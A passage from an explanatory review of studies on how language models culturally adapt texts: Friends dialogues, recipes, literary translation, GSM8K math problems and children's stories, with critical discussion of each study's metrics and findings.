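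% of items edited = 100 − % of annotated items still found in the adaptation

A program searched the new text for each marked item, allowing for small differences in spelling. The score is the percentage of marked items that are gone, so if three of ten remain, the score is 70%. Any replacement counts, so changing Thanksgiving to Halloween would raise the score as much as changing it to Diwali. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage measures how much a model changed and gives little indication of whether the changes were good.

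They therefore used another model, Mixtral 8x7B, as a judge, after checking that its scores for whole dialogues correlated with those of human raters. It first listed every edit and scored each one for correctness (0 or 1), localization (0 to 2) and offensiveness (0 or 1). Then it scored whole dialogues from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated items edited | 45% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
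| Edits of any kind | 3,256 | 12,177 | 5,747 |
| Edits judged correct | 99.05% | 99.79% | 99.87% |
| Average localization per edit (0–2) | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| Edits judged offensive | 0.43% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
| Dialogue: localization (1–5) | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Dialogue: naturalness (1–5) | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Dialogue: content preservation (1–5) | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Dialogue: offensiveness (1 is best) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
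| Dialogue: stereotyping (1 is best) | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

Some of these measures hardly separate the models. Nearly every edit was "correct", yet Singh and colleagues conclude that the models often struggled to use Indian items coherently. One reason may be that an edit can suit its own line but make the conversation less coherent. The number of edits is more informative. Llama-3 8B made almost four times as many edits as there were annotated items, so it must have rewritten much that wasn't foreign to India.

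The prompt limited how deep these adaptations could go by fixing the characters' names, the speakers and the number of lines. Singh and colleagues also say they mainly studied the top two levels of the iceberg, which leaves out the values at the bottom. A localization score of 4.44 out of 5 therefore means that the scene has plenty of suitable Indian references, though it may still be American in other ways.

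### What localization costs

Llama-3 70B scored much higher than Llama-2 70B on localization (4.44 against 3.53), but lower on content preservation (4.27 against 4.56) and naturalness (4.05 against 4.32). It also produced more stereotypes. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because a model that edits less has fewer chances to damage the original. Llama-2 70B left more than half of the annotated items unedited.

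One scene shows how adaptation can damage a dialogue. Franny comes back from Florida and guesses at once that Monica has slept with someone. Llama-2 70B moved the holiday to Goa and left the guess as it was. Llama-3 70B turned the sex into "a romantic getaway". Llama-3 8B wrote "You got married, didn't you?", which implies that Franny missed her friend's wedding and doesn't know who the groom is. The prompt had asked for changes to taboo subjects, and replacing sex with marriage does touch on norms, unlike replacing a dish. But the model left the surrounding lines unchanged, and they only make sense if Monica has had a fling. Llama-3 8B also broke the rule about names and called Monica "Nalini Goyal". Her lover, Paul the Wine Guy, became Rohan the IT guy, which is close to one of the clichés on the judge's list.

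The same trade-off appears in recipes. *Culinary Crossroads* (Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2025) adapted 500 Latin American recipes for cooks in Spain. The recipes were already in Spanish, so they needed no translation. The study measured cultural fit with a classifier trained to estimate, from a recipe's title and ingredients, how likely it was to come from Spain. It measured preservation with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The table compares three open models from 2024 with a search program that retrieved existing recipes from Spain.

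| Source of the adapted recipe | Cultural fit | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.404 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.468 | 0.370 |
| Search for an existing Spanish recipe | 0.511 | 0.295 |

Each gain in fit comes with a loss of similarity. One of the systems that Hu and colleagues built scored 0.590 for fit, higher than the real Spanish recipes. The real recipes may have scored lower because the search had picked ones close to Latin American dishes. But the result also suggests that a generated recipe can get a high score by using typically Spanish ingredients. The classifier isn't given the cooking steps, so a model could swap the ingredients, leave the method unchanged and still score well. Hu and colleagues mention earlier research that found models making this mistake.

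Part of the trade-off comes from the measures themselves. Any change to a recipe tends to make it less similar to the original, even if the adapter wanted the change. Mir and colleagues had made the same complaint about BLEU, an older score based on shared words. The content preservation mark in the *Friends* study is better in this respect, because the judge had to disregard "cultural style" and consider only the message, the humour and the emotional effect. Replacing Florida with Goa should not lower that mark, but the missed wedding should lower it a lot. So the drop from 4.56 to 4.27 probably reflects some real loss.

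How much a dialogue loses when it is localized depends on the model. Llama-3 70B scored higher than the smaller Llama-3 8B on all five dialogue criteria, including localization and content preservation. The more localized dialogues from Llama-2 70B tended to sound less natural, but those from Llama-3 70B showed no such pattern. A more capable model can apparently localize more with less damage, so the size of the trade-off in 2024 is a poor guide to the newest models.

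### Fitting one culture while keeping another

For Singh and colleagues, anything visibly American that stays in the text lowers the localization mark. A newer rubric takes the opposite view of such remnants. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested translations of sentences from classic novels, such as *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*, in twelve language directions. They mark each translation from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and take the average:

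- **Contextual accuracy:** the culture-specific item means what the author intended.
- **Cultural adaptation:** the item suits readers of the target language.
- **Functional equivalence:** the sentence does the same job, such as criticizing or persuading.
- **Fidelity:** the literal meaning survives.
- **Naturalness:** the sentence reads like native prose.

To score cultural adaptation, the rater imagines being a reader in the target culture. A translation can earn a 7 if it conforms to that culture's norms without any conflict and retains the "core cultural elements" of the original, or if it is already widely accepted. A translation that keeps Thanksgiving and adds a short explanation could score well here, whereas Singh and colleagues would treat Thanksgiving as an item that the model had failed to localize.

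The two demands can conflict, as one of the Chinese sentences shows. It uses a saying about a slow bird that has to set off early to keep up with the others, which people use to speak modestly about their own lack of talent. The model translated it as "the early bird". A model judge that saw only the source and the translation gave this a 7 for cultural adaptation because English readers know the idiom. When Yuan and colleagues also showed the judge a professional translation, the score fell to 4 because the model's translation had lost the slow bird and the humility. The English idiom is about the reward for being early, so it makes a modest speaker sound rather self-satisfied.

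A translator could keep the bird slow and write "a slow bird has to start early". This preserves the image and the modesty, but no English speaker says it. "I'm not quick, so I start early" sounds natural and modest but has no bird. The choice depends on whether the core of the saying is the bird or the modesty, and the rubric doesn't define "core". Another of the researchers' examples points towards the modesty. The Chinese equivalent of "speak of the devil" names Cao Cao, a warlord of the late Han dynasty, and Yuan and colleagues present "speak of the devil" as the better translation even though it drops him. This is presumably because the English phrase serves the same purpose in conversation, whereas "the early bird" serves a different purpose from the saying about the slow bird.

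Their instructions to human raters include a harder case, a passage about a woman's body from *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Vague wording would distort the novel's lack of shame, while a literal translation might be censored or criticized on moral grounds. The instructions describe both risks but don't rank them, so two raters could both follow the rubric and give the same translation very different marks.

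This may be why the cultural adaptation score hardly moved when Yuan and colleagues changed the prompt. When they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to put naturalness and cultural appropriateness first, its naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94 and its fidelity score fell from 5.10 to 4.94, but its cultural adaptation score only rose from 5.17 to 5.19. No model in the comparison gained or lost more than about 0.1 on cultural adaptation. DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, got slightly worse on all five dimensions.

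A shallow translation can also do well on this rubric. When scoring cultural adaptation, the judge must consider only the listed items in each sentence, and each sentence appears without the surrounding chapter. The judge therefore can't notice when a character's decision makes no sense to the new readers. With the original prompt, every model in the comparison got its highest mark on cultural adaptation.

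The conflict is easier to resolve when somebody has stated what the text is for. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, a test in which graders check a chatbot's medical answers against written criteria. In one case about a cough syrup, a criterion deducts marks for a wrong statement about the product. If the adapter replaces only the drug's name, the criterion will penalize an accurate answer about the Japanese syrup's ingredients. The adapter has to rewrite the criterion so that it still penalizes a mistake. Drafts by language models handled routine substitutions reliably, but structural changes like this needed a specialist.

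In that case, a shallow adaptation keeps nearly all the wording and still fails on content preservation, because the content to preserve was the rule's purpose. Stories seldom come with a statement of purpose, but an editor could write one for Emily's scene, such as "a daughter leaves home and her parents give their blessing." Raters in Kochi could then say whether "it's your life" sounds like a blessing.

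## Which parts of a text do models change, and which do they leave alone?

A score for a whole text gives little idea of what the model did to it. In their June 2026 audit, Suchdev and Lovato recorded what models did to each name, dish, currency and holiday in a set of arithmetic problems, without scoring quality. Their results show fairly clearly which items models replace, but two of their three best-known examples of failure are weaker than they look because of how Bengali speakers talk about money and school.

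### Sixty problems in seven languages

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 English word problems that AI researchers use to test arithmetic. Suchdev and Lovato picked 60 that were rich in cultural detail. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each adapted every problem for speakers of Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi in India, Urdu and Sindhi in Pakistan, and Italian and Sicilian in Italy, producing 1,260 adaptations in total. Nothing in the prompt indicated what to change.

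The 60 problems mention 309 items. These include students, car parts and breakfast as well as obviously cultural things, because Suchdev and Lovato wanted to see what the models would treat as cultural. Three models and seven languages produced 309 × 21 = 6,489 item transformations to label. GPT-4.1 located the words corresponding to each item, and the researchers checked its suggestions by hand. They then translated the new words back into English with Google Translate to compare them across languages.

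Claude's Sicilian version of one problem shows how the labels work. In the original, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon $5 for her first lost tooth and smaller sums for the next five teeth.

| English problem | Sicilian version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon | Carmela | Localized |
| dollars | euro | Localized |
| $ | the word "euro" | Type changed |
| the tooth fairy | *a Fatina di li denti*, the tooth fairy | Preserved |

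The other two labels are "generalized", for a vaguer word, and "missing", for an item that has disappeared. The labels are quite literal, so writing "euro" instead of a currency sign counts as a change of type, although it makes no difference to the reader.

One annotator labelled all the transformations, and a second relabelled 966 of them. They agreed on 91% of those, with a high kappa of 0.86. But neither knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, and their agreement was highest for Bengali. Two people who can't read a language can still agree if they rely on the same English back-translation. They consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases, but only those they had recognised as ambiguous.

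### The scale from names to weddings

To compare kinds of item, Suchdev and Lovato calculated an adaptation balance:

Adaptation balance = rate of localization − rate of preservation

The balance for a kind of item is 1 if the models always replaced it with a local counterpart and −1 if they always kept it. They replaced 95.7% of personal names with local ones and kept 4.1%, so names have a balance of 0.916. They mostly kept life events, such as weddings and university admission, which have a balance of −0.895.

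| Kind of item | Cases | Preserved | Localized | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency names | 105 | 0% | 94.3% | 0.943 |
| Personal names | 1,176 | 4.1% | 95.7% | 0.916 |
| Foods | 126 | 7.9% | 86.5% | 0.786 |
| Currency symbols | 651 | 0.5% | 29.2% | 0.287 |
| Drinks | 105 | 41.0% | 52.4% | 0.114 |
| Cooking methods | 63 | 0% | 0% | 0.000 |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 44.6% | 38.4% | −0.062 |
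| Occupations | 210 | 52.4% | 29.5% | −0.229 |
| Life events | 105 | about 93% | about 4% | −0.895 |
| Roles such as "student" | 105 | 99% | 1% | −0.980 |

A few kinds of item score exactly 1 or −1, but on very little evidence. Car parts score −1 based on 21 cases, all from a single mention tested in each of the 21 combinations of language and model. The score for personal names is much more reliable because it is based on 56 mentions.

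Scores near zero are harder to interpret. Drinks score near zero because the models kept some and localized others. Cooking methods also score near zero, but the models never kept or localized them, and always generalized them, changed their type or dropped them. The models almost never kept the dollar sign, and usually wrote the currency as a word. The score leaves those cases out, which makes it look as if the models often kept the symbol.

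The scale is also a poor measure of depth. People marry in both Lahore and Ohio, so a model is right to keep a wedding as a wedding. But weddings in the two places differ in who pays, how many guests come and what they bring. Someone adapting an English problem for Punjab might want to change forty wedding guests to four hundred, and the audit has no label for that change. Suchdev and Lovato say that the scale describes what models do and shouldn't guide what they ought to do.

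People who adapt texts have some of the same priorities as models. Suchdev and Lovato cite research in which teachers changed names, settings, activities, foods, family references and celebrations, and a comparison of textbooks from Shanghai and England in which organizations changed less often than customs did. Some researchers define the task as replacing items, so a shallow adaptation counts as complete. In *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025), for example, a program replaces the names, organizations and currencies in translated word problems with local ones and leaves the structure of each problem identical.

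Still, the models made other changes besides swapping an item for its counterpart. They preserved mythical characters, such as the tooth fairy, in 14% of cases and localized them in another 14%. In the remaining 71% or so, they used a vaguer word, substituted a different kind of thing or left the character out. These figures come from only two mentions, but such changes can affect more than a name. If the tooth fairy became a grandmother, for example, a relative would be giving the child money, and the family would have a different custom.

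### How far the three models agree

All three models treated an item the same way in 62.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases they also produced the same word. The second figure includes items that all three left unchanged, so they agreed on a new substitute less often. When all three localized an item, they could easily choose different substitutes. For example, Sarah might become Giulia in one Italian version, Sofia in another and Chiara in the third.

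In their slides, Suchdev and Lovato describe this as models disagreeing 67% of the time and putting pupils in different "cultural worlds". That description seems too strong for a choice between Giulia and Chiara, and their paper accepts that several substitutes can be equally valid. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's wording vary between runs, and each model adapted each problem only once per language, so Claude, for example, might have chosen a different name on a second run.

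Each model's habits are more informative, because they were much the same in all seven languages. Suchdev and Lovato call Claude the most interventionist and GPT the most conservative. Gemini was the most likely to turn an item into a different kind of thing. Claude and GPT-4.1 were the most alike, treating 77% of items the same way.

*MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, found a similar difference when it compared two models for adapting its test situations. GPT-4o, from 2024, mostly translated culture-specific items directly, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, adapted more of them. The study therefore used Qwen3-32B and had people check and revise the results. A teacher who finds that an adaptation changes too little could get a different one by switching models, though a model that changes more also has more chances to make mistakes.

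### Does adaptation make the problems less varied?

Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a set contains many different things and no single one dominates. If *p* is the share of cases in which a particular name appears, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the names and the result is in bits. Suppose eight problems each mention one child. If the children have eight different names, each name has a share of 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. It would take three yes-or-no questions to find out which name a given problem uses. If there are four names and each appears twice, the entropy is 2 bits. If there are four names but one of them appears five times, it falls to about 1.55 bits, because guessing the common name would usually be right.

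The researchers sorted the items into 26 categories, such as names, food and money, and compared the entropy, or variety, of each category before and after adaptation. Average entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The smallest loss was 0.062 bits, for Gemini in Sicilian, and the largest was 0.296 bits, for Gemini in Hindi. Losses tended to be largest in Urdu and Sindhi. Correcting for small samples raised the average loss from 0.21 to 0.25 bits. The 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in all but two combinations, Gemini in Italian and Gemini in Sicilian.

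Most categories barely changed, but personal names lost 2.64 bits of entropy, equivalent to cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth. Names alone account for roughly half of the average change across all 26 categories. Many of the other categories were too small to show much either way. In categories with five cases or fewer, 82% of the comparisons showed no difference.

The second-largest loss, 0.59 bits for life events, probably isn't real. The models kept about 93% of life events as they were, so only seven or eight changed across all 21 combinations, too few to lower the average that much. The back-translation is a more likely cause. Each combination had only five life events. If all five were different in English and Google Translate gave two of them the same English name, such as "marriage" for both a wedding and a marriage ceremony, the entropy would drop by 0.4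 bits even though the pupils' version had lost nothing.

A drop in variety can also be the right result. The variety of money terms fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi. If dollars, cents and the dollar sign all become rupees, the adapted problems have fewer words for money but are no worse.

The loss of names is harder to attribute to the translation program, which is more likely to spell one name in two ways than to merge two different names. That error would make the adapted problems look more varied than they are. But the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The model received each problem separately, without any indication that Sofia had already appeared in ten others. A teacher with all sixty problems would probably notice the repetition. The English names also came from many human writers, and no teacher adapted the same problems for comparison.

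The audit shows what happens when people send problems to a model one at a time, as an app or a busy teacher might. It doesn't show that a model can't vary its names, because Suchdev and Lovato used only one prompt. Putting all the problems in a single request, or supplying a list of names already used, might make the names much more varied.

### An egg hunt at Eid

In Urdu and Sindhi versions of an English problem, adapted for Pakistan, an Easter egg hunt became an "egg search competition on Eid". Eid is a sensible choice of holiday for most pupils in Pakistan, but hunting for eggs isn't an Eid tradition. Suchdev and Lovato think the models followed a simple rule of replacing a Western holiday with a regional one, without accounting for how people celebrate it.

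As in the first Lakshmi scene, the model changed the festival, here from Easter to Eid, but kept its activities. The audit still counts the change as localization. Suchdev and Lovato also don't say how often this happened, so the example shows only that it can happen.

People in parts of Pakistan do play an egg game at Eid. Aaj News' *Traditional game of egg fight in Balochistan on Eid* (2024) describes players knocking boiled eggs together, and the one whose egg breaks first loses. Dawn's *Yes, its still Eid in Pakistan* (2011) includes a photograph of the game in Quetta, the provincial capital, and calls it traditional in some parts of Pakistan and neighbouring Afghanistan. This game is probably not the source of the models' version, since nobody searches for anything in it, but it would have made a good replacement. A problem could start with a boy who brings twelve eggs and breaks five,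 which would keep the eggs and the counting and give both a reason to be in the story.

Even a problem about egg fighting would not suit every pupil in Pakistan. A Sindhi-speaking child in Karachi may never have seen an egg fight, and might find a problem about sweets or new clothes more familiar.

### Taka for pupils in India

When the models adapted problems for Bengali-speaking pupils in India, they used *taka*, the name of Bangladesh's currency, in 77 of 101 cases involving currency. In the comparable Hindi cases, they always used rupees. Suchdev and Lovato conclude that the models associate Bengali with Bangladesh even when the prompt names India.

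But Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*. People in Bengal have always done so, as Islam explains in *Taka*, an entry in the encyclopedia Banglapedia. India's central bank does too. The Reserve Bank of India's Bengali press release *অন্তরীণ ‘L’ বর্ণ এবং রুপী চিহ্ন বিশিষ্ট এক টাকার কাগজী মুদ্রা প্রকাশ* (2016) calls a new one-rupee note *ek taka*, or "one taka". So a pupil in Kolkata who reads that a pen costs ten taka will think of ten rupees.

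Many of the 77 cases may therefore be good Indian Bengali, so 76% shouldn't be taken as an error rate. A Bengali reader would have to check each problem for other signs of the country, such as its cities or institutions. The audit gives one such sign, an adaptation in which a model replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song in 1905, before Bengal was divided between two countries, so people in Kolkata know it too. It is still a strange choice for an Indian schoolbook, which suggests that the confusion may be real in some cases.

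The labels overall show no sign of general confusion. Suchdev and Lovato compared how the models treated each kind of item in different languages, on a scale from 0 for identical treatment to 1 for completely different treatment. Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi, the three languages of the Indian prompts, were 0.23 to 0.25 apart. Urdu and Sindhi were closer, at 0.18, while Italian was 0.30 to 0.39 from the South Asian languages. But this comparison can't settle the question either, because replacing dollars with taka and replacing them with rupees both count as localization.

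### Third-graders who stayed third-graders

Suchdev and Lovato's main evidence that models leave deeper structures alone is that the models kept the word "third-graders" in every language. Italian children of that age are in *terza elementare*, Pakistani children in Class 3 and Indian children in Standard 3. If the models did not account for these differences, their texts presented the American school system as universal.

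But "Class 3" and "Standard 3" are English terms, and the adaptations were in other languages. An English-language textbook from the Indian state of Maharashtra, Balbharati's *Mathematics Standard Three*, uses the local English term. The Bengali edition of the national textbook, NCERT's *গণিত মেলা*, uses *tritiya shreni* ("third class"), which is also the natural Bengali translation of "third grade". A model could therefore have used the exact phrase in the pupils' own textbook, and the annotator would still have labelled it as preserved if Google Translate had turned it back into "third grade".

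The paper doesn't include the translated phrases, so it is unclear how many of these cases were mistakes. A literal version would be easier to recognise in Italian, where *terzo grado* suggests a police interrogation. The researchers have published their data, so anyone who reads these languages could check.

Even a real mistake in the name of a school year would be fairly shallow. The name belongs at the top of Katan's iceberg because a reader can look it up. A school bake sale would be a better test of deep adaptation, because it assumes that children sell cakes to raise money for their school and that parents think this is normal. A model could give the school year its proper local name and replace the brownies with samosas without changing either assumption.

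### Would newer models do the same?

The results describe models as they were in mid-2025, and Suchdev and Lovato say that newer versions may behave differently. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit with models released in 2026. Suchdev and Lovato plan to ask native speakers of all seven languages to judge the adaptations, which would help with the doubtful Bengali cases but would still cover only the 2025 models.

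Mistakes like the egg hunt seem more likely to have disappeared than the repeated names. Better information about Pakistan should reduce such mistakes, but even a model that can produce hundreds of Sicilian names may keep repeating a few if it handles each problem separately, with no record of the names it has already used. A repeat of the audit could easily test this by giving the same model the sixty problems once separately and once all together.

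## Does the story underneath change?

Counting names and currencies can't show whether the events of a story also change. Bhatt and colleagues tried to measure this by asking models for children's stories for 193 nationalities, removing the words that identified each country, and comparing what was left. If the same phrases recurred across nationalities, the models had probably been filling in a template. The stories had no source text, so the results apply only loosely to adaptation.

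### Removing the words that give a country away

The prompt asked for a story in English on a given topic for a child of a given nationality. Of the 125 topics, 90 came from the World Values Survey and two other frameworks for comparing values, because such topics should bring out differences between cultures. For example, a survey question about corruption in the respondent's country became the topic "corruption". Each model wrote five stories for every combination of the 125 topics and 193 nationalities, or 120,625 stories per model. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, which date from 2023 to early 2025.

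To find the words that belong to a country, Bhatt and colleagues scored every word by its normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) with each nationality. The standard formula is

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = ln [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / ( *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*) ) ] / ( −ln *p*(*w*, *c*) )

Here *p*(*w*) is the share of all words in all the stories that are the word *w*, *p*(*c*) is the share that occur in stories for country *c*, and *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share that are the word *w* in stories for country *c*. A word equally common in every country's stories scores 0, and the maximum is 1. Suppose that every country's stories have the same total length and that "cricket" makes up one in a thousand words of the Indian stories. Its score for India is 0.43 if no other country's stories mention cricket, and 0.24 if nine other countries' stories mention it just as often.

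They then replaced the top-scoring words for each nationality with a mask, starting with the top 1% and working up. At each step, they tested the stories on a classifier, a program trained to identify the nationality from the text. It was nearly perfect on the original GPT-4o mini stories, with an F1 score of 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for guessing. They considered the masking sufficient once the classifier did no better than guessing.

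The last step was to compare the masked stories on each topic in pairs, using two measures of shared wording. In the Kerala example, "Emily flies home to Ohio for Thanksgiving" and "Lakshmi flies home to Kochi for Onam" both become "*mask* flies home to *mask* for *mask*".

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run of words, divided by length | "flies home to": 3/7 = 0.43 | the whole sentence: 7/7 = 1 |
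| Four-word sequences in both, divided by all different ones | 0/8 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

The paper describes the first measure as the longest common *substring*, an unbroken run of words, in its text, but as the longest common *subsequence*, which may skip words, in its results table. For the two original sentences, the subsequence would be "flies home to … for", which scores 4/7. The published scores, between 0.01 and 0.04, fit only the substring, because two 600-word stories would reach a subsequence score of 0.01 just by each containing the word "the" six times.

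### How much wording is left in common

Masking 9% to 17% of the vocabulary was enough to make the classifier fail. After masking, stories for different nationalities shared more wording, for all five models and on both measures.

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Shared four-word sequences, before | After | Rise | Rise in longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 0.0299 | 0.0376 | 25.8% | 21.8% |
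| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 0.0161 | 0.0206 | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 66.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.0093 | 0.0125 | 34.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0.0218 | 0.0282 | 29.4% | 23.3% |

The phrase "There lived a young boy named *mask*" appears in stories for all 193 nationalities, where *mask* stands for a name such as Timmy in America, Liwei in China or Arjun in India. "*Mask* became a role model" appears for 192 nationalities. "Loved to play *mask*" appears for 58, where *mask* stands for baseball, cricket, hockey or football. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models' localization is mostly templated.

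The percentages look large because the starting scores are low. If two GPT-4o mini stories each contain 600 different four-word sequences, a score of 0.0161 means they share about 19, and 0.0206 means they share about 24. More than 95% of the sequences still differ after masking.

That doesn't rule out a common template, because two stories that the same model writes for the same country and topic also share little exact wording. After masking, they would share about 29 sequences. By this measure, GPT-4o mini's stories for different countries are 83% as alike as its stories for one country, up from 74% before masking. Across the five models, the figure after masking ranges from 71% to 89%. This comparison supports the conclusion better than the percentage increases do, because it accounts for how much a model's wording varies even when the country and topic stay the same.

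### Does the masking remove only names and dishes?

The lists of markers behind the "11% of the vocabulary" figure must be long, and they include more than names, cities and foods. Bhatt and colleagues print six examples of stereotypes from GPT-4o mini's markers for India. Stereotypes make up 1.09% of that list, so it must contain at least about 550 markers. The six examples include "religious" and "vegetarian", which describe how people live.

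This matters because the method treats any word typical of one country as a marker, whatever it refers to. Suppose only the Indian stories were about a cousin's wedding or a flood in the monsoon. "Cousin", "wedding", "flood" and "monsoon" would all score highly for India, so the program would mask them and remove a specifically Indian plot before testing for one. Bhatt and colleagues expect that a story shaped by its culture throughout would need far more masking. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much more. They didn't apply the method to stories by Indian and American writers, which might also become hard to tell apart at 11% masking, or only at 40%.

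The classifier's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bhatt and colleagues trained it on complete stories and report no retraining on masked ones. A classifier that can identify India from the name Arjun doesn't need to learn anything about Indian plots, so it may fail without the names even if the plots differ. Heavy masking can also cause errors of its own. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that heavily masked texts often fall outside the range of a language classifier's training data, which probably makes its answers inconsistent. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) faced a similar problem in its image experiments and dealt with it by retraining on masked images.

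The masks can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier did better when the program hid an equal number of random words. But the similarity scores suggest that the classifier missed some signs of nationality, since masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than those for different ones. Bhatt and colleagues accept that some signs remain. A new classifier trained on the masked stories could show how much information about nationality they still contain.

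The random words also served as a control for the similarity scores. Hiding them made stories for different nationalities less alike. It didn't make stories for the same nationality less alike, probably because the program hid different random words for each nationality. If it hid "home" in the Indian stories but not in the American ones, "flies home to" would no longer match, although both contain it. The drop in similarity may therefore not confirm that hiding the cultural markers had exposed a template. A fairer control would hide the same words in every story.

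Comparing stories for the same nationality avoids this problem. Within a nationality, hiding random words raised GPT-4o mini's score for shared sequences by 3%, while hiding cultural markers raised it by 14%. For Gemma 3, hiding random words raised the score by 44% and hiding cultural markers by 45%. Much of Gemma's 66.7% rise across nationalities, the largest in the table, may therefore come from the masking itself.

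### Shared wording and shared plots

Even a perfect measure of shared wording would miss many shared plots. The believable Onam scene opens with "Lakshmi comes home to Kochi the day before Onam". After masking, that sentence shares no four-word sequence with the one about Emily, but in both a daughter comes home for a holiday. Stories with different plots can also share wording, such as the stock children's story opening "There lived a young boy named".

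In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) compare plots more directly by asking which of two stories is closer to a third in theme, course of action and outcome. In their example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. A story in which Alex loses a ring while swimming and Karen retrieves it for him is closer to Anna's than one in which Brian finds his own lost backpack. On 400 sets of real plot summaries, a program that counted shared words chose the same story as human raters 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hatzel and colleagues selected only difficult cases, so word counts would probably do better on ordinary ones.

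*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) takes a related approach, with a human baseline and newer models. It used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with stories that people had posted in reply. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from the same prompts. A program then judged which of two stories was closer to a third in themes, actions and outcomes, and it agreed with human raters 82% of the time. Given a model's story to match with either a human story or another model's, the program chose the human one in only 9% to 17% of cases. Even when the story to match was by a human, it chose another human story over a model's only 31% of the time.

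D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models write something like an average story, which resembles each human story a little but lacks the variety among them. Telling the models to make each story as different as possible from the earlier ones helped little. The prompts didn't specify a nationality, so the study can't show whether the newer models would give an Indian and an American child the same plot. It does show that large and newer models also lack variety, and that people given the same prompt write more varied plots than the models do.

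The masking method also can't measure whether a story suits its country. *TALES* (2025) classifies the errors that cultural insiders found in model-written stories, which include events that would be unlikely in the story's country. The masking method would count such an event as cultural variety if its words were typical of stories for one country.

### Which markers are offensive?

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes that language models proposed and people then rated. Its offensiveness ratings run from −1 (not offensive) through 0 (neutral) to 5 (most offensive). In figures that appear to be for GPT-4o mini, 61 countries had at least one stereotype among their markers. The average rating was 0 or lower for 42 of them and above 0 for the other 19, most of which are in the Global South, particularly Africa and West Asia. The markers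 for Syria included "violent", and those for Bangladesh included "beggar".

The paper's abstract describes the markers for these 19 countries as offensive on average. But the averages cover only the markers that match a listed stereotype. Even for Australia, which had the highest share of matches, under 2% of the markers matched. The averages may also depend on very few words. Three people rated each stereotype, so a single word could produce the average of 3.667 for Syria or 2.667 for Bangladesh.

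The matching also ignores context. The beggar in a Bangladeshi story may be someone the hero helps, and the violence in a Syrian one may be a storm. Llama 3.3 70B's markers for South Africa include "apartheid", which could come from a story about how it ended. It is still worrying if such words appear mainly in stories for poorer countries, but somebody would have to read the stories to tell whether they are offensive.

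### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, did read the stories, or at least some of them. In January 2025 they had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed each time. (Without the word "potential", the model had tended to summarise existing novels.)

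Most of the stories have the same plot. Somebody who lives in a small town, or has returned to one from the city, finds that the community is losing touch with its past. They organise a festival or similar event, and the town revives. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the heroine holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman meets a guardian spirit in the forest, who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance. Romance is almost absent, and serious conflict mostly stays in the background.

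Rettberg and Wigers point out that this isn't a typical Norwegian plot. Askeladden, the best-known hero of Norwegian folk tales, leaves his family to seek his fortune, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home. The plot that GPT-4o mini used is closer to that of a Hallmark film, a type of formulaic American television romance, but without the love story. The New York Times analyzed 424 of these films and found that in 40% of them the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up.

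A reader can see that the festivals in the Ghanaian and American stories serve the same purpose in the plot, even when the two stories share no phrases, but close reading doesn't scale. Rettberg and Wigers concentrated on the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories, sampled many others, and found little new after the first ten for each country. They didn't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow that plot or collect human stories for comparison.

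They also ask whether their prompt caused the similarity, and it may have, because a story about rediscovering one's heritage is a fairly obvious response to a prompt that specifies only a nationality. Bhatt and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, but asked for children's stories on set topics. The phrases that recur in their study suggest a different plot, in which a boy learns a lesson at school and becomes a role model. If so, GPT-4o mini seems to use one plot per kind of request, whatever the country.

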